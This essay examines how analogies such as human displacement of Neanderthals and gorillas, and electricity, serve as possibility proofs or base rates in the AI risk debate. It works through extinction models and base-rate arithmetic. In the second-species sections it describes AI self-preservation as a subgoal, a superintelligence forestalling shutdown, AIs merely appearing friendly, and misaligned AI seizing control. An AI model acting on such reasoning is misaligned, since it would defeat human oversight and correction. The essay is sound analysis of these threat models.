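# Possibility proofs and base rates: how the two sides of the AI risk debate use analogies

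## Two jobs an analogy can do

The debate over AI risk concerns whether artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower most of humanity, how likely that is, and what governments and companies should do about it. Much of the argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. There is no historical record of superintelligent machines, so people on all sides reason from comparisons. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI, including "the new electricity" and humanity's evolutionary successor.

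Those two comparisons often meet in an exchange like this invented one. A person who fears an AI catastrophe points out that modern humans once shared the planet with Neanderthals and other close relatives, all now extinct, so a more capable kind of creature can displace a less capable one. A person who doubts the catastrophe answers that electricity also alarmed people, killed some of them, and took decades to remake industry, and that humanity came through it as it has come through every other invention. Each speaker leaves thinking that the other ignored the point.

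Both speakers can be right, because one made a claim about what can happen and the other about how often such things happen. A house can burn down in a street where none has burned for fifty years. Likewise, the other hominids did vanish, and no invention has yet wiped out humanity.

A possibility proof is an actual case that someone cites to show that a kind of event can happen. By itself, it doesn't show how often such events happen. A base rate is the frequency of an event among comparable past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use the base rate as a starting estimate for a new case.

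Pessimists here are people who think a catastrophe caused by AI is likely enough to dominate policy, and optimists are people who think one very unlikely, whatever they think of AI's other harms. Both labels are rough. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, objected to pitting "doomers" against "optimists" because, outside a handful of internet personalities, few people who raise safety concerns claim that humanity is doomed. He wrote that a completely unregulated electricity generation market would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls advocates of utility regulation "electricity doomers". "Optimist" fits some people just as badly. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology akin to electricity, as opposing both utopian and dystopian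 visions of AI. They count as optimists here only because they doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

### What one case establishes, and what a count establishes

A single true instance is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. If someone holds that toolmaking creatures never lose their place to more capable ones, one case of displacement proves them wrong, however many times no displacement occurred. The pessimist can fairly search all of prehistory for the worst case, because how the case was found doesn't affect whether it refutes the claim.

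Showing how often something happens takes more evidence than showing that it can happen. Twelve bridge collapses are a rate of 60% if there are twenty bridges and 0.06% if there are twenty thousand, so judging how dangerous bridges are requires counting them all. The count has to include the bridges that didn't collapse, which get the least attention, and whoever does the counting has to decide beforehand what qualifies as a bridge. Electricity is a single case, so on its own it is as poor a basis for a frequency as the hominids are. To make it part of a base rate, the optimist has to name a class, such as all general-purpose technologies, and count how the cases in that class turned out.

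The pessimist may then reject the optimist's reference class and propose another, such as encounters between species, which the optimist may reject in turn. Forecasters call this reference-class tennis. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) disputed that AI belongs in the optimists' class, calling it "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

Some competing analogies do the same job. In the copyright suits that Maas describes, the plaintiffs liken image generators to collage tools that hold compressed copies of their training pictures. Some critics prefer to compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, because the models store no such copies. Both sides want their comparison to settle whether copyright law governs the training, so anyone who accepts one has to reject the other. The hominid and electricity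 analogies do different jobs, so a reader can accept both.

### Plausible and probable

Philosophers drew a similar distinction without reference to AI. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes an analogical argument as one that starts from known similarities between a source (the familiar case) and a target (the case in question) and infers that some further feature of the source plausibly holds in the target too. "Plausibly" has two meanings. On the probabilistic reading, the analogy gives the conclusion some degree of probability. On the modal reading, which has no degrees, the hypothesis has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation.

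Joseph Priestley's reasoning about electricity in 1769 is modal. He noted that a hollow charged shell has no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravity inside it, and he suggested that electrical force, like gravity, follows an inverse square law. He used the analogy to single out this hypothesis from the many that were consistent with what was known at the time. Bartha writes that insisting on a probability in such a case "distracts attention from the point of the argument".

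An older dispute shows how the two readings can cause a misunderstanding. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that because the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, it is "not unreasonable" to think that they harbour life. The logician Susan Stebbing found the argument "not unplausible" because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about the properties that might matter. Their views can be reconciled if Stebbing was judging whether the idea deserved consideration and Mill was judging how probable it was.

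The same distinction limits what a possibility proof can establish. The disappearance of the Neanderthals shows that displacement can happen among hominids, but concluding that AI could displace humans takes a further inference from source to target. Under Bartha's model of a good analogical argument, the arguer must state what connects the known similarities to the outcome in the source, and the target must contain no critical difference that would break the connection. If the Neanderthals disappeared because of a gap in general capability, the inference to AI is fairly direct. If they disappeared because two populations were competing for the same food and land, the arguer must explain why machines would compete with humans in a comparable way. The hominid case therefore gives AI displacement modal plausibility, which falls a little short of proof that it is possible.

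Two of Bartha's objections to Mill's account of analogy also apply to estimating frequencies from precedents. Mill thought that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, the chance that they share any other property is 0.9. Bartha objects that this ratio depends on how one counts properties, and that no correct way of counting exists. He also objects that the known properties aren't a random sample, because an advocate of the analogy highlights similarities while a critic plays up differences. Similarly, electrification can be counted as one technology or dozens, and an optimist who goes looking for false alarms will collect a biased sample. Such selection makes a frequency unreliable but doesn't weaken a possibility proof, so a pessimist who wants only to refute "never" can legitimately choose a striking case, while an optimist who wants a rate cannot.

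### The arithmetic

A catastrophe can occur only if it is possible, so its probability splits into two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(possible) × P(catastrophe given possible)

P(possible) is a person's confidence that no law of nature, economic limit or feature of machines rules out the catastrophe. P(catastrophe given possible) is the probability the person assigns to the catastrophe if nothing rules it out. A possibility proof changes P(possible). For example, the hominid case might raise P(possible) from 0.2 to 0.95 and leave P(catastrophe given possible) unchanged.

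| Reader | P(catastrophe given possible) | P(possible), before and after | P(catastrophe), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 0.02 | 0.2 → 0.95 | 0.4% → 1.9% |
| Worrier | 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.95 | 10% → 47.5% |
| Worrier who had already granted possibility | 0.5 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 47.5% → 47.5% |

The proof multiplies both the doubter's and the worrier's estimates by 4.75. The doubter's is still below 2%, while the worrier's rises to near 50%. They now agree about what can happen and differ only on P(catastrophe given possible), but the gap between their estimates has grown from 9.6 percentage points to 45.6. A possibility proof can therefore succeed completely and still leave two people further apart.

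Few people may start as low as 0.2. The sources disagree about where even Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known advocates of the electricity comparison, start. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and the forecaster Eli Lifland, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor do not necessarily reject the possibility of superintelligent models and doubt only that such models will arrive within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027* (a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years), attributes to them the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". A possibility proof should change their view very little if the debate account is right, but a great deal if the AI Futures Project is.

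The jump from 0.2 to 0.95 also needs explaining, because the reader already knew about the Neanderthals. In Bayesian terms, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H when Pr(H | E and K) is greater than Pr(H | K), where K is everything the person already knows. If E is already part of K, the two probabilities are equal and E confirms nothing. Bartha describes ways around this. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies show that a new hypothesis is serious, and so help to set its starting probability. Other Bayesians let people revise their starting probabilities on reflection, without following a rule. On either view, a possibility proof leads the reader to set a probability they had never set, or to correct one they had set carelessly. The same is true of the optimist's record of harmless inventions, which the reader also already knew.

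The two jobs are connected because a possibility proof, though it supplies no frequency itself, can shrink the class from which the optimist takes one. Most inventions never had any means of ending humanity, so a class that covers all inventions would contain few catastrophes or none, however dangerous the exceptions were. Suppose that none of the 1,000 inventions in a class caused a catastrophe, but only ten had the means to. A reader with no idea where AI belongs can draw on all 1,000 cases, while a reader whom the pessimist has persuaded that AI belongs with the ten has only those ten to go on, which is little evidence.

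### The role hypothesis

According to the role hypothesis, the two sides talk past each other because pessimists offer analogies as possibility proofs and optimists offer them as base rates. If this is true, pessimists whose analogies are criticized should defend them as showing only what can happen, and should look elsewhere for reasons to think it likely. Optimists should present their analogies as frequencies within a reference class that they are willing to name and count. Disputes should also shrink once someone points out which role an analogy is playing. Pessimists should agree that their analogy doesn't make catastrophe likely, optimists should agree that the event it describes did happen, and both should then discuss how probable catastrophe is, given that it is possible.

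Rival explanations of the disagreement lead to different expectations. If the sides only start from different prior probabilities, naming the analogy's role won't settle the dispute, because the doubter and the worrier in the table may already understand each other fully. If they disagree about the burden of proof, meaning which side must produce evidence before others accept its view, each will accept the other's claim but deny that it matters. If they disagree about what kind of thing AI is, they will argue about whether the comparison fits at all.

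The written exchange between the two camps gives that last rival some early support. Narayanan and Kapoor object to pictures that rank species along a scale of intelligence. They argue that intelligence across species is not well defined, and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment, which technology has expanded for humans. The AI Futures Project replies that whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein may have no answer, but that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and that nobody could make good predictions about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this. The two sides disagree here about whether "more intelligent than us" describes anything, and neither is counting cases or arguing merely that something is possible.

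The electricity analogy can also be used for something other than a possibility proof or a base rate. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor said in his debate with Lifland that he expected industries to need decades to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity and the internet. That is a claim about speed, and a slow technology could still be dangerous. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* makes a base-rate argument of its own, that forecasts of revolutionary change recur throughout history and none has come true at the speed and scale predicted. It mentions the computing pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s who expected human-level machines within a decade or two, but it does not list the forecasts it is counting or look for any that underestimated the change.

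Eight cases test the three predictions, beginning with the hominids. The questions for each case are which job the analogy does, whether it does that job well, and whether the other side answers the claim its opponents actually made.

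## Modern humans and the other hominids

Pessimists cite the other hominids in support of the second species argument, which holds that building AI more capable than humans would put us in the position that less capable species are now in relative to us. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version, which he uses when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. He says that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems that can do most of what a human mind can) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He calls this reasoning "very far from airtight". If he has time for a third sentence, he adds that we won't be able to stop superintelligent AIs that end up pursuing goals in conflict with our interests.

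### From "can" to "will"

The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the argument as a question in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines, given what became of gorillas in a world with humans. He calls this the gorilla problem. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, he writes that chimpanzees and other species survive only "because we deign to allow it".

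The AI Impacts research group's wiki page *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) quotes several other versions. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why the Neanderthals hadn't flicked humanity's off switch, since they "certainly had reasons". He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent agent could do this much better. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that if two species both want to be the dominant one, "they are going to have conflict".

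Popular versions of the analogy emphasize how many hominids have gone extinct. The Day's *A new species prepares to be born* counts nine hominids alive at one time and describes the strangers who appeared among the Neanderthals as "just a few degrees smarter". It also describes them as better suited to a changing climate, so it doesn't attribute their success to intelligence alone. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also treats AI as a species-level concern in *I Am Bing, and I Am Evil*, a 2023 essay about Microsoft's chatbot. He argues that people had no such concerns until the atom bomb forced them to think beyond nations. In September 2026 Hoel called for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines".

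Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives a much fuller statement. Human intelligence, he writes, lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. If AIs become better than us at these tasks and don't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo, who was then moving from technical safety research to a PhD, defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

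- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they differ from ours and trade off against them.
- Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligent AIs, and then that misaligned ones would gain control. He is less confident that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals. The precedent of apes and hominids supports only the claim about control, which Ngo already trusts, and does little for the two claims he doubts most.

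AI Impacts condenses the argument into a much stronger form: humans dominate other animals primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities, so if another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will lose control over the future, and AI will be that species.

| Version | Conclusion | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | A more powerful second species is scary | A reaction |
| Russell | Humans may not be able to keep control | What can happen |
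| Bostrom | A superintelligent agent could forestall an attempt to switch it off | What can happen |
| Ngo | There is a significant chance that humans lose control | A probability |
| Altman | Two species that both want dominance will conflict | What will happen |
| AI Impacts | Humans will lose control of the future | What will happen |

To get from "can" to "will", the arguer needs a law that more intelligent species generally dominate less intelligent ones. AI Impacts notes on the same page that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them. This counterexample doesn't affect the weaker claim that a more intelligent species can dominate a less intelligent one. Russell quotes *The Economist*'s review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which said only that the implications of introducing a second intelligent species were "far-reaching enough to deserve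 hard thinking". That is a claim of plausibility in the modal sense.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Even the weaker claim requires a case in which one group displaced another because it was more capable. Neanderthals originated in Eurasia around 400,000 years ago and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, around the time modern humans from Africa took over their territories. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) describes the reasons as still unclear and sorts the proposed explanations into four groups, which can overlap: demography, environment, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding.

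Competition is the explanation closest to the second species argument. Its supporters have credited modern humans with a wider diet, more efficient ways of getting food, and above all better minds, citing art and complex tools as evidence. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, object that many such studies assume modern humans must have had an advantage, since the Neanderthals lost, and then look for what it was. They tested this assumption by simulating competition in which neither species had an advantage.

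Their simulation has two regions, Africa and Europe (with the Levant), each holding a fixed number of bands. At each time step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another random band from the same region replaces it. About once every ten steps, a band of modern humans leaves Africa for Europe. If Europe has room for N bands, the migrants' chance of establishing themselves is proportional to 1/N, and most fail. But modern humans take over all of Europe every time, because more of them keep arriving, while Neanderthals cannot return once their last band dies out. The takeover time grows roughly with N², because in a larger Europe migrants are less likely to establish themselves and take longer to spread when they do.

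Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each assumed size of Europe's population and compared the length of coexistence with an archaeological estimate of 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, the comparison would rule out their model only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. When they also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa, with equal migration in both directions and one Neanderthal band for every ten African bands, the Neanderthals won about one time in ten. A selective advantage of around one in 10,000 would hardly have changed the results, and perhaps even an advantage of one in a hundred would not have if the groups in contact were small. Even if the Neanderthals had been fitter, they would probably have lost unless their advantage was very large, so nobody can infer from the outcome which species was more capable.

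In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled Neanderthal populations with no modern humans present. They used a matrix of birth and survival rates by age, and a simulation of individual lives in VORTEX, a program that conservation biologists use for endangered species. The birth and death rates came from data on modern humans, so the simulated Neanderthals were no worse at surviving than we are. The researchers started with populations of 50 to 5,000 and ran each scenario ten times over 10,000 simulated years.

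Inbreeding comes first in their title but mattered little in their simulations. They measured it by the number of recessive mutations a person carries that would be lethal if inherited from both parents, which is between 0.58 and 3.2 in modern humans. Within that range, only populations of 50 ran any risk of extinction, and the lowest published estimate of the total Neanderthal population is 5,000. Even if those 5,000 had lived in a hundred isolated bands of 50, every band would have had to die out, which happened to a population of that size in only about one simulation in ten.

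Allee effects mattered far more. These are the difficulties that animals face when their numbers are low, such as finding a mate, and for cooperative species finding help with hunting and childcare. Vaesen and colleagues modelled the effect on births as

E = p₀ × N / (N + A)

where E is the share of females who give birth in a year, p₀ is what that share would be without Allee effects (0.33, or one birth every three years), N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. With N at 1,000, all ten runs ended in extinction once A reached 301. That value of A lowers E to 0.25, or one birth every four years. Gaps of four years are ordinary among recent hunter-gatherers, whose averages range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. So small a change is enough because the population grew by only about 0.8% a year to begin with.

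These figures are themselves only a possibility proof that Neanderthals could have died out this way. Nobody has estimated A for Neanderthals or for modern humans. *Living on the edge* (2019) reports a similar fragility using survival rates instead of births. A fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children leads to extinction within 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4% does so within about 10,000. The paper also tests disease and fighting as causes. If diseases caught from modern humans had cut infant survival by 10%, the Neanderthals would have vanished much faster than the archaeological record suggests. They also lived too thinly spread for disease or fighting to explain more than local losses.

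The Neanderthals' earlier history counts against the climate explanation. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia 145 ka to 30 ka* (2024) estimates how much land had a climate that suited them. The area was shrinking when they disappeared, but it had been about as small roughly 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived each time. One difference the last time was the arrival of modern humans. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) finds that suitable territory stayed stable or grew while the Neanderthal population fell. It suggests that scattered groups became trapped in poorer areas, cut off from one another, and that modern humans may have kept them out of better ones. It also notes that nobody has substantiated direct confrontations between the two species.

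Interbreeding is the hardest explanation of the Neanderthals' disappearance to turn into a warning about AI. People today carry Neanderthal DNA, and on the dilution account, small groups of modern humans kept arriving and interbreeding with the Neanderthals until no separate Neanderthal population remained. Altman has something similar in mind when he calls a "merge" between humans and AI probably our best-case scenario. But if the dilution account is right, the Neanderthals disappeared as a distinct kind even though they merged with the newcomers.

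### Whether intelligence was the cause

The timing of the Neanderthals' extinction suggests that modern humans played a part in it. The Neanderthals' effective population (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random genetic change) had been no more than about 3,900 since around 400,000 years ago. They survived at that level for more than 350,000 years, then vanished after some 12,000 years of overlap with modern humans. If they died out through bad luck that was equally likely to strike at any time, the chance of it happening during the overlap would be about 3%. This figure is crude, since a shrinking habitat could have made extinction by bad luck more likely later on.

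In two accounts of the Neanderthals' extinction, modern humans do them real damage without being cleverer than them. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that bands of modern humans settled between Neanderthal bands and kept them from exchanging mates, which made small groups more vulnerable to the Allee effects and inbreeding already threatening them. On this view, modern humans sped up an extinction that would probably have happened eventually. In Kolodny and Feldman's account, modern humans took over territory through repeated migration.

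Kolodny and Feldman say there is "fairly convincing circumstantial evidence" of a difference in intelligence. During the overlap and in the 10,000 years after it, population densities in many parts of Europe rose by a factor of two to ten, art became more common and tools grew more complex. They suspect that these changes were a result of the encounter, not its cause. In the Levant, the two species' tools from just before the replacement are indistinguishable. In Siberia, East Asia and Australia, which modern humans also settled, the full set of advanced behaviours appears only 10,000 to 20,000 years later. Comparisons of genes and skulls haven't settled the question either.

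Neither modelling team claims to have shown that modern humans had no advantage. Both offer their models as null hypotheses, the simplest explanations, which more complex ones must improve on, and Kolodny and Feldman think differences between the species very likely affected fitness. Superior intelligence may well have helped modern humans replace the Neanderthals, but a possibility proof needs more than a case in which intelligence may have been the cause.

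Gorillas are better evidence on this point. People clear the forests that gorillas live in and decide which forests to protect, and random drift can't explain that. The remaining dispute is about which human abilities are responsible. AI Impacts lists the objection that humans dominate other species more through culture, the ability to store and pass on knowledge, than through individual cognitive abilities. This is compatible with Ngo's argument, because he expects AIs to copy themselves and learn from one another. Another objection is that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but don't dominate anyone. Russell uses a similar observation about apes to argue the other side, noting that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans but that this hasn't protected them.

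The two precedents therefore have opposite weaknesses. It is fairly clear why gorillas lost out to humans, but gorillas never had a civilisation or plans for the future, and they aren't extinct. Neanderthals were much more like us and did go extinct, but it isn't clear that cleverer rivals were the reason. Pessimists who cite such cases together, as Bostrom did with chimpanzees and Neanderthals, can easily give the impression that a single case has the strengths of both.

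The Neanderthals' small population is the other obstacle to drawing lessons from them about ourselves. In the Allee equation, a population of eight billion would suffer the same loss of births only if A were about 2.4 billion instead of 301. If the Neanderthals died out because there were so few of them, we can learn little about AI from their extinction. A pessimist could make a stronger case from the migration model, since companies can keep making copies of AI systems and extinct humans couldn't come back. That comparison works only if humans and AIs compete for places that just one of them can occupy.

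### "Gorillas did not design humans"

Critics often reply that gorillas did not design humans. AI companies, by contrast, choose what their systems will want, test them and discard the ones that behave badly. Carlsmith concedes the point. He compares AI to aliens on their way to Earth, but adds that "we get to build the aliens in question".

How much the difference matters depends on whether designers can control what their systems want. Russell thinks they can't under the usual approach, because nobody can state human objectives completely and correctly, and the machine will pursue the flawed objective it was given. He adds that a machine given almost any objective will acquire subgoals such as staying switched on and gathering resources, since it can't achieve the objective otherwise. Ngo partly disagrees. He thinks the objective used to train a general system is better understood as a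 tool for shaping its motives than as a specification of its goal. He thinks our tools for shaping motives are inadequate, much as evolution's were for human motives, so the machine comes to want something that nobody told it to want.

Another weakness of selection by people is that developers who keep the AIs that appear friendly may be selecting only for the appearance of friendliness. Carlsmith notes in passing that developers train AIs to seem human, and that the AIs may have incentives to seem more human, and closer to us, than they are.

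Hominids also had a built-in drive to survive, which AIs may lack. Ngo credits human success to "our relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence, and he worries that his own arguments about AI goals may be too anthropomorphic. The usual answer is Russell's point about subgoals, which gives machines a reason to compete with us for energy and materials even if nobody builds in a wish to survive. This supplies the competition that was missing from the analogy between hominids and AI.

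In these replies to critics of the analogy, Russell and Ngo defend their conclusion with arguments about how machines acquire goals, and they don't mention apes or Neanderthals. The role hypothesis predicts this of people who meant the analogy only as a possibility proof. Humans also have opportunities that gorillas never had, because humans design the machines. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their true objective, which he expects to make them more controllable and deferential. The objection therefore bears mainly on how likely a catastrophe is if one is possible, and Ngo had already allowed for it by limiting his claim to the case where there is no concerted effort at prevention.

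### How doubters respond

Russell's article rebuts about a dozen arguments from people who dismiss the risk. He chose them, so they may not be the best available, but they give a rough idea of whether doubters use base rates. Only about three appeal to the record of past machines. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. In the third, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that every technological innovation has frightened people.

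The induction argument is the clearest example of the two sides talking past each other. The doubters Russell paraphrases treat a past rate of zero as proof that the event is impossible, though no base rate can prove that. Russell lists their argument among those that "hardly merit refutation" and doesn't consider the more modest version, that the record makes such an event unlikely.

Many of the other arguments are about the nature of AI. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun sees no reason for AIs to have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, denies that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. All three object to the step from hominids to machines,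 so a stronger argument from prehistory wouldn't persuade them.

Russell ends by placing the burden of proof on the doubters, who he says have failed to explain why superintelligent AI "will necessarily remain under human control". That standard suits doubters who claim that a takeover is impossible, but not those who think it is only very unlikely.

Ngo distinguishes more carefully between how likely the second species argument is to be right and how seriously to take it. He borrows Russell's illustration that if a message from space said aliens would land within the next century, we should prepare even if we doubted the message and didn't know whether the aliens were hostile. He writes that people who disagree about how seriously to take the argument often don't disagree much about how likely it is. Two readers commented that he must have meant the reverse. Much of the dispute is about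 the burden of proof if he wrote what he meant, and about probabilities if the readers are right. Either way, Ngo doesn't think a bare possibility is enough. In a footnote he warns against claiming that AI safety should be a major priority even if the probability of catastrophe is much less than 1%.

### How much the case establishes

Humans have taken control of the future of other great apes because of our abilities, whether those are individual intelligence or the culture it makes possible. This is enough to refute the claim that a more capable kind of creature can never end another's control over its own future. The evidence that this has happened to creatures much like us is weaker. The Neanderthals vanished, and modern humans probably contributed, but whether they did so by being more intelligent is unresolved.

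The case also leaves open whether people can build superintelligent machines. Suppose a doubter puts the chance of that at 0.4, and the chance that such machines could displace us at 0.5. P(possible) is then 0.2, the starting figure in the earlier table. If apes and hominids raise the second number to 0.95, P(possible) rises to 0.38. It rises to 0.95, as in that table, only for a reader who was already sure that superintelligence could be built. For the doubter who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 if it is possible, the overall estimate rises from 0.4% to about 0.8%, and raising it much further would take evidence about machines.

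## Counting the species that humans displaced

People who make the second species argument rarely say how many species a more capable one has displaced, or what share of all species these make up. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), counted such cases to estimate a base rate for the harm that AGI more capable than humans might do. If AI would affect humans as humans have affected other animals, the share of animal species that humans have wiped out is a first guess at the chance that AI wipes us out.

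He argues that animals are fair evidence because most arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general. Russell's point about subgoals, known as instrumental convergence, should therefore apply to clever animals as well as machines, and researchers can examine the animals' record.

Across all the classes he tried, his prior (the probability before any argument specific to AI) that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average is about 0.03% or about 4%, depending on the kind of average. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control are much higher, from 5% to 60%. He concludes that a single-digit or low double-digit percentage risk of extinction fits the record, and that most classes don't support a probability above 50%. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and offers the numbers as a starting point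 for people to adjust.

### From classes to a number

Freitas-Groff used six classes: the emergence of a much more capable species, known extinction threats such as asteroids, governments and corporations, past inventions, AI systems to date, and defective consumer products. For each, he estimated the frequency of extinction or some milder failure, the share of resources captured, or both.

Humans are the obvious member of the species class but only a single case, so he also widened the class to the eight living species of great ape, and then to about 450 species of primate. As far as he knows, only humans among them have caused widespread extinctions, so he divided the human figures by eight and by 450. According to one of his sources, half of all megafauna species (animals of roughly 45 kg or more) died out after humans arrived, which becomes 6.25% per great ape species and 0.11% per primate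 species. He also added invasive mammals, which needn't be cleverer than the animals they meet but have abilities that the local ecosystem has never faced. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters did not raise it.

Freitas-Groff made one estimate for a species' whole existence and others for the first ten and fifty years after it emerges. Humans presumably wiped out nothing in their first fifty years, so in calendar time the human figures for the two shorter periods are zero. *Things usually end slowly*, an essay on extinctions and collapsed civilisations, defends using calendar time because past catastrophes were slow, and anyone who expects a rapid one needs strong evidence. Freitas-Groff expects AGI to move faster than a biological species, so he also measured time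 in computations. He estimated how many computations human brains had performed by the time the megafauna disappeared, and put the chance that AGI would match that number at 24.7% within ten years and 100% within fifty.

He then combined the two timescales, giving them equal weight for resources. This halves the average share from 12.0% over a species' existence to 5.99% over fifty years. He wrote that he treated extinctions the same way, but that average falls by only a quarter, from 8.91% to 6.69%.

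Before averaging, he replaced every zero and every one with the next most extreme value in the set, a step called winsorising. He did this because the geometric mean multiplies its inputs, so a single zero would make the whole estimate zero. He weighted measures equally by default, but gave near-duplicates less weight and occasionally followed his intuition about which measures were better. Among the classes, he gave species the most weight and known extinction threats the second most.

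| Species class | Lowest to highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinctions, whole existence | 0 to 67% | 8.91% | 1.19% |
| Extinctions, first 50 years | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Extinctions, first 10 years | 0 to 16.5% | 1.64% | 0.102% |
| Resources captured, first 50 years | near 0 to 50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |

The 67% is the share of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) that vanished after humans arrived. The paper's decimals suggest more precision than it has. It later gives the fifty-year means for extinctions as 8.24% and 0.907%, and its summary of AI's future share of the economy lists a mean lower than the minimum.

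### Why the two averages differ

The arithmetic mean of the fifty-year extinction figures is nearly thirteen times the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff took the geometric mean of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are

odds = p / (1 − p)

He raised each of the odds to the power of its weight, multiplied the results together, and converted the product back into a probability. A simplified example gives equal weight to just three of his inputs, the 50% for humans, the 6.25% for great apes and the 0.11% for primates. Their arithmetic mean is 18.8%. Their odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011, and the cube root of the product is 0.042, which is a probability of 4.0%.

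| Inputs | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Without the primate figure | 28.1% | 20.5% |
| Without the human figure | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Almost all of the arithmetic mean comes from the human figure. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the smallest input, and dropping the primate figure raises the geometric mean fivefold. Widening the class further, to all mammals, could lower the geometric mean even more without adding any evidence about what clever species do.

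The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the three definitions is correct but doesn't know which, because a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 50% adds nearly 17 percentage points to the average, whatever the other figures are. The geometric mean suits someone who treats the figures as three noisy measurements of the same quantity. The first description seems closer here, since the three figures come from dividing a single extinction count by different numbers.

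On that reading, the estimate depends mostly on the probability that AI resembles humans rather than just another clever ape. A pessimist would put that probability near one, since the second species argument is about a species with general intelligence, and would get something near 50% for large animals. Freitas-Groff admits that the human case may be special, and that if it is special because humans are the most intelligent species, the threat from AI could be larger than his averages suggest. Counting displaced species can't settle whether AI resembles humans in this way, because the estimate already assumes a probability for it.

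### Counting the megafauna by hand

More recent data come from *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024), in which Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues sorted the land mammals of the last 129,000 years by weight and recorded which are extinct. Most of the large species died out in the last 50,000 years. The figures omit species found only on islands. The totals in the last two rows are sums of the other rows.

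| Adult body mass | Species | Extinct | Share extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 kg | 3,705 | 27 | 0.7% |
| 1 to 22 kg | 784 | 25 | 3.2% |
| 22 to 45 kg | 86 | 18 | 20.9% |
| 45 to 100 kg | 98 | 31 | 31.6% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 119 | 65 | 54.6% |
| 500 to 1,000 kg | 27 | 15 | 55.6% |
| 1,000 kg and over | 48 | 40 | 83.3% |
| All from 45 kg up | 292 | 151 | 51.7% |
| All land mammals | 4,867 | 221 | 4.5% |

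The share from 45 kg up is 51.7%, very close to the 50% that Freitas-Groff took from an older source. But a small change in the class changes the share a lot. It is 32% in the row that includes most adult humans, and 4.5% for all land mammals.

That last figure may not reflect human influence. The AI researcher Steinhardt (2022), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, put the background rate at about one extinction per species every million years, or 4% over 40,000 years. He also wrote that around 34% of all mammals died out in this period, but Freitas-Groff's 34% covers only large and medium-sized mammals. For mammals of all sizes, the share lost on the continents is barely above the background rate, though some extinctions of small animals have surely gone unnoticed because they leave fewer fossils.

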